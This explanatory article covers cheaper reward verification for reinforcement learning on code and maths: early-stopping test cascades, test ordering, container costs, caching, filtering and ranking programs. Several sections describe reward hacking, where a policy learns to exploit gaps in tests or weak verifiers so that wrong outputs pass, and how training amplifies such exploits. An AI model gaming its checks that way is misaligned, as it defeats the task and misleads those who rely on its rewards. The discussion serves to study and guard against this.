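# Cascaded, multi-fidelity and cached verification for cheaper rewards in reinforcement learning

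## What a reward check costs and three ways to spend less

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem, a programming exercise or a formal proof. A program then compares the answer with a key, runs the code against tests or checks the proof, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of language-model training, introduced the name. Until then, the reward usually came from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer.

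That program has to run on every attempt. Checking the final number in an algebra problem takes almost no time, but a single check of software, a proof or a physical simulation can take seconds or minutes. A training run needs many thousands of checks, so designers look for ways to check less. Some of these methods leave the rewards unchanged, while others change what the model learns and occasionally make the results much worse.

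### The training loop

The *policy* is the model being trained, and training changes how likely it is to produce each output. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, including any calls to outside tools. The *verifier* is the program that checks a rollout and returns a verdict, which the trainer uses to compute a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

At each training step the trainer takes a batch of prompts and samples a group of rollouts for each one. The verifier scores them all. The trainer then works out how much better or worse each rollout did than the rest of its group, and adjusts the policy's weights accordingly. A common way of making that comparison is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a further network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward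 to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the *group-normalised advantage* of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose two rollouts in a group of eight pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update, in the stripped-down form that Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give, is

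$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $\eta$ for the step size, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives to output $y_i$ on prompt $x$. Outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less. Working systems add limits on how far one step can move the policy, but the direction comes from this sum, and the verifier's verdicts are the only place where the quality of the work enters it. If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing, although the verifier has run eight times.

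### Where checking costs time and money

If a training step produces 1,024 programs as rollouts and the verifier runs each on 200 tests at 0.05 seconds per test, the step requires 204,800 test runs. These take 10,240 seconds on one processor, or about 2.8 processor-hours. Sixty-four processors would finish in 160 seconds. Over 500 steps, verification would take roughly 1,400 processor-hours.

The batch size and test count in the example above are realistic. Nous Research trained *NousCoder-14B*, a model for competitive programming, on batches of 1,024 rollouts with hundreds of tests per problem. But the example may underestimate the time per test. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a study of training on mathematics and code, 64 parallel workers took about 552 seconds on average to check 1,024 programs, against 3.9 seconds for 1,024 mathematics answers. Because of this gap, the team proposed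 training on the two subjects separately. If the workers were busy throughout, each program took about 35 processor-seconds, while the example assumes 10. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) gives a similar estimate from a different setting, with 20 to 30 processor-seconds per program and 250 to 400 processor-hours to test 42,496 programs.

Checking isn't always the bottleneck, though. When a coding agent explores a repository for half an hour before submitting a patch, the final test run adds relatively little time. *Dockerless* (2026) timed 7,680 such rollouts and found that they took 2,308 seconds on average, while computing the reward added 41 to 180 seconds, depending on the verifier. *LEGO-RL* (2026) likewise found that verification added little time on average, but with a long tail of slow cases, which can delay training if the trainer has to wait for every verdict before it updates.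 A trainer can also check finished rollouts while the policy is still generating others. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), where a step of the largest model took about an hour, checking overlapped with generation enough that shortening the verifier's time limit did not shorten the step, although the processors running the checks still had to be paid for.

Reducing the time and hardware that reward checks use is most worthwhile when rollouts are short and checks are resource-intensive, or when a check ties up scarce hardware, for example when timing one candidate GPU program takes 30 minutes. Tool calls inside a rollout can also tie up hardware by leaving GPUs idle for a sizeable part of the rollout.

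### Three ways to check less

A *cascade* is a sequence of checks, usually ordered from least to most resource-intensive, that an early result can end. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that code meets its specification. Tan attempted the proof only if the program built.

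Designers can also mix checks of different *fidelity*, which is how closely a simulator or check matches what it represents. For example, they might train a robot controller mostly in a fast, crude simulator and occasionally run it in a slow, accurate one to correct the results.

The remaining option is a *cache*, which stores earlier results for reuse. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, when the policy resubmits an unchanged program within a step, the system returns the stored verdict instead of running the verifier again.

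### Exact and approximate savings

The natural baseline for comparing these savings is the *full check*, the most complete verification the designers have, such as the whole test suite or the accurate simulator. An *exact saving* gives the same reward as the full check for every output the policy might produce, including later in training, so agreement on a sample of current rollouts doesn't prove that a saving is exact. An *approximate saving* gives some outputs a different reward.

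For a cascade of tests the distinction comes down to a little logic. Let the full check be 200 tests, $T_1$ to $T_{200}$, each returning 1 or 0, and let the reward be 1 only if all of them pass:

$$V(y) = T_1(y)\times T_2(y)\times\cdots\times T_{200}(y)$$

A *quick check*, a faster verification run before or instead of the full one, might consist of the first 20 of the 200 factors. If any of them is 0, the whole product is 0, so the verifier can reject the program at once and the reward is exactly right. If all 20 are 1, the product could still be 0 or 1. Every program that passes the full check also passes the quick one, but some wrong programs pass only the quick one. A quick check that is part of the full check can therefore reject programs without error, but passing it is never enough to justify acceptance.

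The savings can still be large. If three quarters of the 1,024 programs fail somewhere in the first 20 tests, and only the rest go on to the remaining 180, the step needs at most 66,560 test runs, which take about 0.9 processor-hours instead of 2.8. But the saving comes entirely from programs that fail, because a correct program has to run every test. Once the policy has improved enough that three quarters of its programs pass the first 20 tests, the same cascade can take 2.2 processor-hours. Running only those 20 tests would take under 0.3 processor-hours at any stage of training, so it is always tempting to accept programs on them alone, which would make the reward approximate instead of exact.

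This argument depends on three conditions. First, the reward must be all-or-nothing. If the full check instead gives a reward equal to the share of tests passed, stopping at the first failure changes the reward. Second, the tests must be repeatable, which rules out *flaky tests*, those that can pass or fail on the same program without any change. Third, the quick check must be part of the full one. A style checker, or a small model that predicts whether the code will work, can reject programs that the full check would have accepted.

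A cache is exact only if its *cache key*, the information that must match before the system reuses a result, includes everything that affects the result. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a file, patches it and reads it again; a cache keyed on the command alone would return the old text for the second read. A crude simulator will usually disagree with an accurate one on at least some outputs, and the issue is whether the trainer can correct for the difference.

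An exact saving also preserves any errors in the full check, though it adds none. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit in which an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs. Checks that use formal proof can also accept wrong answers if an earlier step is imprecise. *JURY-RL* (2026) translated mathematics answers into the proof language Lean before trying to prove them, and 84.5% of the answers its pipeline accepted were correct.

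### Why an error rate measured before training is not enough

An approximate check can accept a wrong output (a *false positive*) or reject a correct one (a *false negative*). The obvious precaution is to run both the approximate check and the full check on a few thousand rollouts, and adopt the approximate one if they rarely disagree.

For random errors that is a sound procedure. Rad and colleagues model a verifier that flips its verdict by chance, with a false positive rate $\delta_{FP}$ among wrong outputs and a false negative rate $\delta_{FN}$ among correct ones. Everything turns on $J = 1 - \delta_{FP} - \delta_{FN}$. If $p$ is the probability that the policy answers wrongly, then under GRPO

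$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $J$ is positive, $p$ shrinks towards zero, and noise only slows it down. Their experiments on Python tasks showed the predicted switch from learning to unlearning as $J$ crossed zero. By this reckoning a check with 10% errors of each kind, $J = 0.8$, would be a bargain.

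But checks that use little compute rarely make random errors. If a set of twenty tests misses a bug, it will miss that bug in every program that has it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call such errors systematic because they depend on the prompt and the output, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, where the right answer is always known, and deliberately introduced errors into the verifier. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. When the verifier accepted any answer within a fixed relative distance of the right one, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 and accuracy stalled, since almost every rollout earned full reward. When they kept only the half of this range above the right answer, or only the half below, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start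 but the models ended up worse, apparently because a one-sided tolerance steadily pushes the policy towards over- or underestimating.

The verifier did not change during these runs. But its false positive rate is an average over the wrong outputs that the policy currently produces, and training changes those outputs. Suppose one rollout in a thousand happens to exploit a gap in the tests, which is about one per step with 1,024 rollouts per step. If it occurs on a hard problem where the other seven rollouts in the group fail the tests, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65 for a group of eight, the highest value the formula can give. The update makes that output and others like it more probable, so the next batch may contain more of them. This is how *reward hacking* starts, in which the policy earns reward through a flaw in the check instead of doing the intended task.

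*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a split between researchers who hold that RLVR mostly tolerates false positives, with any hacking inherited from the original model, and others who find that training amplifies hacking. There is evidence on both sides. Gupta and Joshi cite a run on basic Python problems with leaky tests in which false positives did not grow over 800 steps. In the arithmetic experiments, rare triggers that tended to accompany wrong answers usually faded because ordinary learning outweighed them. Plausibly, the policy can generalise much more from a flaw that works the same way on thousands of prompts than from a different missing edge case on each problem. If so, a designer should worry more about a uniform shortcut in the check than about scattered holes in the tests, even if the scattered holes produce a higher measured error rate.

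One can't tell from the reward curve which case applies. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved that the complete training record, including every prompt, output, verdict and gradient, looks statistically the same whether or not some of the accepted outputs are wrong. Detecting the errors therefore requires information from outside the verifier. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that information came from a panel of stronger models. Reward from a weak model-based verifier rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores for the same policy improved much less and levelled off.

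A designer who replaced the full check only to save resources is better placed than most, because the full check still exists and can run on a sample of accepted rollouts. It is less clear how large that sample should be. Egashira and colleagues switched back to the perfect verifier at intervals during training. Using it at one step in ten was mostly enough when the fault had made learning stall. When the fault had made accuracy collapse, they needed it at every second step, and even then the policy usually kept producing the trigger.

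## Stopping at the first failed test: NousCoder-14B

The simplest cascade is a test suite that stops as soon as one test fails. Nous Research planned one for NousCoder-14B, the competitive-programming model it released in January 2026. It would have left every reward unchanged, but Nous Research dropped the plan because the overhead of launching the containers was too high.

The run started from Qwen3-14B and took four days on 48 GPUs with about 24,000 problems. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 454 contest problems, rose from 60.79% to 63.35% at the output length used in training, and to 67.87% at twice that length. For each problem, the policy wrote a group of eight Python programs. A program earned +1 if it passed every test and −1 if, on any test, it gave a wrong answer, ran for more than 15 seconds or used more than 4 GB of memory. Group normalisation turns these rewards into the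 same advantages as 1 and 0. Nous Research's figure of hundreds of tests per problem may be high, since Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, counted a mean of 90 and a median of 101 across 16,252 problems from the same dataset.

### When one failure settles the reward

Because the NousCoder reward is all-or-nothing, stopping at the first failure saves computation without changing the reward or giving the policy a new way to exploit it. If the reward were the fraction of tests passed, stopping early could reverse the ranking of two programs. Suppose that, out of 200 tests, program A fails only the first, while program B passes the first 99 and fails the other 101. The full suite gives A a reward of 0.995 and B a reward of 0.495. A verifier that stops at the first failure and counts the passes so far gives A 0 and B 0.495. If both programs are in the same group, the update would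 favour the worse one. After $k$ passes and one failure, the true fraction could be anywhere from $k/200$ to $199/200$.

Some programming contests compromise by grading tests in batches. MCPT's *Submission Grading*, a guide for contestants, describes a judge that gives no marks for a batch if the submission fails any test in it, so the judge skips the rest of the batch after the first failure. Skipping those tests doesn't change the score, but the judge still has to start every batch to compute the total.

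Partial credit leaves fewer groups with identical rewards, which teach the policy nothing. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with all-or-nothing rewards, 60% to 70% of groups typically had this problem. But rewarding the fraction of tests passed scored only 29.4% on their Codeforces problems, against 31.6% for all-or-nothing rewards. They explain that most tests are easy, so a policy can beat its group's average by passing a few more easy ones. They reached 40.4% by giving more weight to tests that the group rarely passed and adding a separate reward for passing every test. Those weights depend on the result of every test on every program, so this method rules out stopping at the first failed test.

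### What it costs to start a container

Nous Research ran the tests on Modal, a cloud service that starts containers on demand. A container is an isolated environment in which untrusted code can run without touching the training machines. The team tried launching one container per problem, one per program and one per test. Each step has 1,024 programs, eight for each problem. If each problem had 200 tests, the three options would require 128, 1,024 and 204,800 launches per step.

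The early-stopping plan belonged to the last of these. The verifier would first run the three to five hardest tests, using the length of the test case as a rough guide to difficulty, and launch containers for the rest only if the program passed. The team decided against it because each launch took time and, more importantly, money. (Its write-up gives the final choice as one container per rollout in one place and one per problem in another.)

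Nous Research gives no figure for the launch overhead, but other teams describe the same problem. According to *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on another large training run, running the code should take milliseconds, but a naive setup on Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers, adds seconds. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) found that some types of environment took up to 110 times as long to start as others. For a task that included cloning a repository and running its tests, the slowest took only about 1.9 times as long as the fastest, because the work itself took most of the time. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells such environments, so they have an interest in the subject, but the pattern is unsurprising.

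Suppose a launch takes one second and a test takes 0.05 seconds. With one container per test, each training step uses 57 hours of container time on launches to run 2.8 hours of tests. The early-stopping plan, with four tests first and half the programs surviving them, would still need 104,448 launches, which take 29 hours. Using one container per program without early stopping takes about 3.1 hours in total. Under these assumptions, Nous Research was clearly right to drop the plan.

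Nous Research could still have kept early stopping. A single container can run the tests one after another and quit at the first failure, which needs no extra launches. If the average program then runs 44 tests, a step takes about 0.9 hours instead of 3.1. Nous Research describes its containers as evaluating every test case, so it may not have used this saving. Correct programs take longer to verify this way, about 11 seconds here instead of one or two, but that hardly matters when the policy takes minutes to write each program.

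The calculation is different if a container has to run all its tests as one job and report at the end. Each batch of tests then has a fixed launch cost $\beta$ plus the cost of its tests, and the verifier runs a batch only if the program has passed all the earlier ones. Harris, Nagarajan and Tan (2025), in *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs*, proved that finding the best division into batches is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. They also studied a more general class of costs with economies of scale. There, always choosing the batch with the lowest cost relative to its chance of finding a failure can do badly, because it can keep choosing small batches when one large batch would be enough. Their remedy is to consider every point at which that process could stop and run all the remaining tests in one final batch.

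For contest programs, that suggests using at most two containers. With the same assumed timings, running all 200 tests in one batch takes 11 seconds. Running four tests first takes 1.2 seconds, and running the other 196 takes another 10.8 seconds for programs that pass those four. If half pass, the average is 6.6 seconds. Splitting the tests saves time on average as long as fewer than about 91% of programs pass the first batch.

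Faster launches would make finer splitting more worthwhile. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts start-up time by a factor of 3 to 22 compared with existing approaches, using a set of small prepared snapshots that together cover the packages most programs need. A 22-fold cut would shorten the one-second launch to about the length of a single test.

### Which test to run first

Inside one container, the remaining choice is the order. A correct program has to run every test in any order, so only wrong programs matter here. Let test $i$ take $c_i$ seconds, and let a wrong program fail it with probability $q_i$, independently of the other tests. The expected time until the verifier stops is

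$$E = c_1 + (1-q_1)\,c_2 + (1-q_1)(1-q_2)\,c_3 + \cdots$$

because the verifier runs each test only if the program has passed all the ones before it.

Take two neighbouring tests, $a$ and $b$, and let $S$ be the probability that a wrong program gets as far as this pair. Running $a$ first adds $S\,[c_a + (1-q_a)\,c_b]$ to the expected time, and running $b$ first adds $S\,[c_b + (1-q_b)\,c_a]$. The later tests make no difference, since the program reaches them with the same probability either way. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves $S\,(q_b c_a - q_a c_b)$, so $a$ should go first whenever

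$$\frac{q_a}{c_a} > \frac{q_b}{c_b}$$

The best order for the tests is from the highest failure probability per second to the lowest, because any sequence that breaks this rule can be improved by swapping two neighbouring tests.

Operations researchers have known this for decades. Butterworth (1972), in *Some Reliability Fault-Testing Models*, studied machines whose components either work or fail, including machines that work only if every component does. Harris and colleagues credit the ordering rule to that paper and to Mitten's work from 1960.

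A hard but slow test may belong later in the sequence, because the rule ranks tests by the share of wrong programs they catch per second of running time. Suppose one test catches 30% of wrong programs and takes 2 seconds, while another catches 5% and takes 0.05 seconds. Their ratios are 0.15 and 1.0, and running the second test first lowers the expected time for the pair from 2.035 seconds to 1.95.

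For ordinary contest problems the distinction probably matters little, because most tests take about the same time. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, timed the original tests in a large contest dataset and found a median of 0.065 seconds, with 99% finishing within 0.463 seconds. They also found that the length of these tests closely predicted their running time in only 4.5% to 7.5% of problems, depending on the type of test. This isn't direct evidence about whether length predicts failures, as Nous Research wanted it to, but it's a reason to prefer records of which tests have rejected programs over length. Early stopping biases those records because tests late in the sequence rarely run, so the verifier would need to run the full suite occasionally to keep its estimates accurate.

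Real tests aren't independent, either. If two tests catch the same overflow bug, the second is nearly worthless once a program has passed the first. The review *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reports that finding the best order is NP-complete when test results can depend on each other, but that a known method finds an order whose expected testing time is at most four times the minimum. A sensible approximation is to repeatedly choose the test that catches the most wrong programs per second, counting only programs that passed the earlier tests.

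A poor test order wastes time but can't change a reward, so a designer can experiment with the order during training without affecting what the policy learns. Running only a subset of the tests is riskier, because a wrong program can pass them all. DeepCoder, whose dataset Nous Research reused, ran only 15 tests per problem.

### The saving shrinks as the policy improves

Suppose each problem has 200 tests and a wrong program fails each one independently with probability 0.2. It then runs about $1/0.2 = 5$ tests before it fails, while a correct program runs all 200. If a share $s$ of programs is correct, the mean is

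$$200s + 5(1-s)$$

At a 20% pass rate, that comes to 44 tests per program, a saving of 78%, but at an 80% pass rate it comes to 161, a saving of less than 20%. Reordering the tests cannot raise the saving above the share of programs that are wrong.

In this example the order hardly matters, because almost any five tests will expose a wrong program. Order may matter more on other problems. Wang and colleagues found that in 53% of the problems in TACO, a common set of programming problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy for Qwen3-8B, meaning that over 80% of the policy's programs passed each one. Training made more tests easy. In the extreme case, a wrong program fails exactly one test out of 200, and without information about which test that is, the verifier runs about 100 tests on average to find it. The table gives the mean number of tests run per program in each case.

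| Share of programs that are correct | Wrong programs fail 20% of tests | Wrong programs fail one test, random order | Wrong programs fail one test, always among the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44.0 | 120.4 | 42.0 |
| 50% | 102.5 | 150.3 | 101.3 |
| 80% | 161.0 | 180.1 | 160.5 |

Good ordering therefore saves the most time early in training and on problems with a few decisive tests. Late in training, correct programs take up nearly all the testing time, which can be reduced by no longer testing problems that the policy has mastered. Nous Research found that the starting model consistently solved about 10,000 of the 24,000 training problems. Testing a group of eight programs on one of these problems takes 1,600 test runs and teaches the policy nothing. Nous Research proposed removing such problems before training, and removing others as the policy mastered them. The *Skywork Open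 Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same kind of removal before a training run on mathematics and code, where the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved 45.4% of the coding problems on all eight attempts. Removing a mastered problem barely changes what the policy learns, but if the policy later forgets how to solve it, the trainer won't detect it.

### Checking while the policy writes

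Nous Research also kept the verifier from holding up training by running it alongside generation. As soon as a worker finishes a program, it sends the program to a container for checking and starts on the next one. In the team's example, there are 256 generation workers and at most 100 containers. If a program takes five minutes to write, the workers produce about 0.85 programs per second, and 100 containers can keep up as long as the average check takes less than 117 seconds. Making checks even faster only reduces the cost of containers.

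Early stopping makes it harder to choose the number of containers. In the first column of the table, the average check grows by a factor of about 3.7 as the pass rate goes from 20% to 80%, so a set of containers that is more than large enough in the first week of a long run could be too small by the end. Wrong programs also get their verdicts sooner than correct ones, so a trainer that fills its batches with whichever groups finish first might include slightly too many failures. This effect is probably small, because checks take seconds and generation takes minutes.

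Faster reward checks can save more time when they don't overlap with generation or updates, but the saving is still limited. In the Skywork run, the trainer generated rollouts, computed rewards and updated the policy one after another. Everything apart from generation and updates took 59 of 309 hours, so even instant reward checks would have shortened the run by at most 19%.

### Time limits and flaky tests

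Early stopping saves the most time on programs that never finish. With a 15-second limit per test, a program that loops forever on all 200 tests would take 50 minutes to run through them all, while a verifier that stops at the first timeout finishes in 15 seconds.

Timeouts are also the least reliable verdicts, because they depend on what else the machine is doing. *Code-R1* (Liu and Zhang, 2025), a project on training code models with reliable rewards, lists timeouts under heavy parallel load as a source of wrong verdicts. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs on the machines that were also doing the training, the programs' speed rankings against human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average. When a typical test takes under a tenth of a second, a generous limit such as 15 seconds protects most programs from ordinary delays that would cause failures under a tight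 limit.

Small error rates add up over a long test suite. If each test independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly failing a correct program, the chance that at least one of 200 tests does so is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%. Stopping at the first failure doesn't change this probability, because one failure means rejection either way. Two runs of the same program can disagree, so a run that stops early may reach a different verdict from a separate full run, but the probability of each reward is the same.

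But if the full check reruns failed tests, a verifier that stops at the first failure without rerunning it will reject more correct programs. The verifier has to rerun the failed test before deciding to stop. One rerun reduces the 18% to about 0.02%, but it also helps unreliable programs. A program that fails a certain test half the time will pass it 75% of the time with one rerun. A reasonable compromise is to rerun timeouts and crashes, but stop immediately on a wrong answer from a program with no randomness.

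Sometimes a program isn't tested properly because the environment fails. The Skywork team rebuilt its first parallel setup after finding that it could crash and return incorrect results. *Code-A1* (2026), which trains a model that writes code against one that writes tests, retries a failed execution up to five times, waiting 60 seconds between attempts, and then assigns a reward of zero. The paper's reason is that a group with identical rewards has zero advantage and so causes no update. That works if the whole group is unresponsive, but if one rollout is lost while others in its group pass, the zero counts as a failure. Setting the lost rollout's advantage to zero would be safer, as Nous Research does for outputs that exceed the length limit.

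Early stopping makes a broken test harder to notice. The test fails nearly every program, so ordering tests by past failures moves it to the front, and verification stops before showing that the programs would have passed all the other tests. Chambon and colleagues cite an audit of the DeepMind Code Contests dataset in which the tests for more than 4,000 problems rejected nearly all correct submissions. In the training logs, such a problem looks like a very hard one with very quick checks. To guard against this, the Skywork team ran the known solution to each problem through all of its tests before training and kept only the problems where it passed.

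## Filtering programs before ranking them: a study on four Python benchmarks

Stopping at the first failed test saves no time on correct programs, which still have to run the whole suite. A small model that reads a program and estimates whether it is correct could save time on those too, but some of its verdicts would be wrong. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off for picking one good program out of many in *Reward Models Enable Scalable Code Verification by Trading Accuracy for Throughput*, revised in February 2026 as *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*. In their main result, running ten tests and then ranking the remaining programs with a small model was about 11.6 times faster than running the full suite and about 8.3% less accurate. They did not train a policy on any of these verdicts, so the result is only limited evidence for how to design rewards.

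### Four benchmarks and 128 programs per problem

The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 Coder wrote 128 Python programs for each problem in four benchmarks: CodeContests, with 165 competitive-programming problems; GSM8K, with 1,319 school mathematics problems that the model answered by writing short programs; and HumanEval and MBPP, with 164 and 378 small functions to write.

The team tried several filters. The weakest checks only that Python can parse the program. Another uses the linter PyLint to look for likely errors without running the code. The strongest run the first one, three or ten tests with a short time limit. A correct but slow program could exceed that limit, so the team kept programs that timed out. GSM8K has a single test per problem, so the test filters don't apply to it.

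Two rankers, with 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters, scored the programs that survived filtering. The team trained the rankers on pairs of programs from CodeContests and GSM8K, one correct and one incorrect, to score the correct one higher. As an alternative to the rankers, the team sorted programs by the number of tests passed and broke ties by how often the model had written the same program.

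Best-of-64 measures accuracy as the chance that the top-ranked program among 64 drawn at random from the 128 is correct. The full test suite sets the upper limit on accuracy, because no ranking can select a correct program if the model wrote none. The table gives accuracy, with programs checked per second in brackets, for the larger ranker.

| Method | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
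| Ranker alone | 6.4% (23) | 80.8% (64) | 69.3% (133) |
| Syntax check, then ranker | 6.9% (24) | 81.1% (65) | 70.5% (145) |
| Linter, then ranker | 6.7% (22) | 81.6% (53) | 69.9% (98) |
| One test, then ranker | 16.9% (58) | 86.0% (61) | 76.8% (127) |
| Ten tests, then ranker | 18.1% (66) | 89.6% (73) | 86.6% (121) |
| Ten tests, then most frequent program | 17.1% (121) | 92.5% (651) | 86.1% (345) |
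| Full suite | 20.7% (3) | 96.0% (22) | 90.0% (15) |

The headline speed is an average over these three benchmarks and both rankers, and the benchmarks differ a lot. With the larger ranker, the gain is 22-fold on CodeContests and only about threefold on HumanEval. (The average ratio is actually 12.6, so the headline seems to count the increase over the full suite's speed.)

The paper's text and its results table give conflicting speeds in two other places. According to the text, the syntax check slows the smaller ranker by a factor of about 10, and the linter slows it by a factor of about 4. In the table, the syntax check makes it up to 16% faster and the linter makes it 16% to 46% slower. The smaller ranker is also less than 1.5 times as fast as the larger one according to the text, but about 2.3 times as fast in the table. The table is more believable, because the syntax check alone processes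 more than 5,000 programs per second and could hardly cause a tenfold slowdown.

### What each filter was worth

On average, the syntax check removed only 1.3% of the candidates and the linter only 2.6%. Current models rarely write Python that doesn't parse. The syntax check is fast enough to be worth running anyway, but the linter generally took more time than it saved. The linter can also reject a correct program, for instance because of an error in a branch that never runs.

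Tests removed far more. On CodeContests, ten tests removed 90% to 97% of the candidates, measured in tokens, depending on which model wrote them. The first test accounted for most of this. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it removed 89% of the output, while all ten removed 93%. On HumanEval, where most programs were correct, ten tests removed 19%.

The ranker added little once the tests had run. Choosing the most frequent program among those that did best on ten tests was more accurate than using the larger ranker on HumanEval, about equal on MBPP and one point worse on CodeContests. It was also 1.8 to 9 times as fast. With programs from a 14-billion-parameter model, the ranker gained about two points on CodeContests and lost about one each on HumanEval and MBPP, so it might be worth running on very hard problems. In a training run, however, a ranker would need GPUs that the policy also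 uses, while tests run on ordinary processors.

A ranker is also fast only when its input is short. Orlanski and colleagues leave repository-scale tasks, where an attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens, to future work. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied a four-stage cascade for choosing among 16 attempts at a software repair. For one agent, writing the attempts took about 850,000 tokens per task, and processing them with a learned verifier took about as many again. The cascade replaced the verifier's first pass with a score computed from internal activations that the policy had already produced while writing. Across three agents, this cut the tokens used for verification by 49% to 62%. Compared with each agent's usual verifier, the share of tasks solved rose from 59.3% to 60.1% for one agent and from 46.6% to 47.7% for another, and stayed at 54.2% for the third.

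### Why removing programs made the ranking more accurate

Filtering should save time, and it should also improve accuracy with the same ranker, because Best-of-64 depends almost entirely on the first few places in the ranking. A random 64 of the 128 programs includes the top-ranked one with probability 1/2. The second-ranked program decides the outcome only if the first is absent, so its weight is about 1/4, and the third has a weight of about 1/8.

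Suppose the ranker places wrong programs first and third and correct programs everywhere else. The score is $1 - 1/2 - 1/8$, or about 0.37. If one test removes the first program, the other wrong program moves up to second and the score doubles to about 0.75. Removing a wrong program from the bottom of the list would not have changed the score.

Orlanski and colleagues checked this by looking up where the ranker had placed the removed programs. The five highest-placed removals on each problem had an average position of 108 out of 128 for the syntax check, 55 for one test and 43 for ten. Removing programs with syntax errors hardly helped because the ranker had already put them near the bottom. The tests caught programs that looked good but failed when run. Some of these had mistakes that barely change how a program reads, such as one wrong character (a single slash where integer division needs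 two) or removing items from a set while looping over it.

### Removing duplicates

Before ranking the programs, the team ran each one through Black, a tool that rewrites Python in a standard layout, and kept one copy of each distinct text. Two programs that differ only in spacing then need only one check, and skipping the second doesn't change the results if the tests are repeatable.

How many checks removing duplicates saves depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. At a temperature of 0.2, the 128 programs for a HumanEval problem included only 16 distinct ones on average, so removing duplicates avoided 87% of the checks. At 1.0 there were 101 distinct programs, and the saving fell to 21%. On CodeContests at 1.0, nearly every program was different. Training needs varied rollouts and usually compares them in small groups, so its savings will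 tend to be closer to those at 1.0, at least until the policy produces mostly the same answer.

A trainer that removes duplicate programs must still give every copy its reward. In a group of eight with four identical correct programs and four different wrong ones, the mean reward is 0.5 and each correct rollout has an advantage of +1. If the trainer discards the extra copies, one program in five is correct and its advantage is +2, so the trainer updates the policy as if it had sampled only those five programs. Orlanski and colleagues avoided a similar distortion in their scores by repeating each result as often as its program had occurred. Reusing a verdict across training steps is a form of caching and raises further problems.

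### Choosing an output and training on a check

The model in this study stayed fixed. Every filter received the same 128 programs, so a flaw in the filter could affect only which one it selected. If one program in a million exploits a gap in the tests, picking the top one of 64 programs selects such a program at most 64 times in a million. Training has no such limit because it changes the model, which can learn to produce exploits more often. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, nearly all wrong answers eventually passed the faulty verifier.

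Researchers usually measure the shift with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of outputs before and after selection. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites an upper bound of $\log N - (N-1)/N$ for picking the best of $N$, or about 3.2 for 64 programs. The actual shift can be much smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which it is at most $\log 2$, or about 0.7, for any $N$.

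Bad checks can also undermine selection. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that false positives from weak unit tests limit what a fixed model can gain from repeated attempts. When wrong answers were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that optimising too hard against a learned reward eventually harms the real objective under both selection and reinforcement learning. The harm grew more slowly with KL divergence under reinforcement learning, but training can continue long after selection has reached its limit.

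Training also uses many more of the verdicts than selection does. If a ranker puts the right program first in a group of eight but scrambles the other seven, selection still picks the right program. A trainer that uses the scores as rewards computes advantages from all eight, so the scrambled scores push the policy in the wrong direction.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two learned verifiers for software repairs that were almost equally good at selecting attempts, with gains of 4.7% and 4.5%. When they were used as training rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The verifier that made training collapse was worse at separating correct attempts from incorrect ones across the whole range of scores, and its scores were about three times less reliable as estimates of the chance of success.

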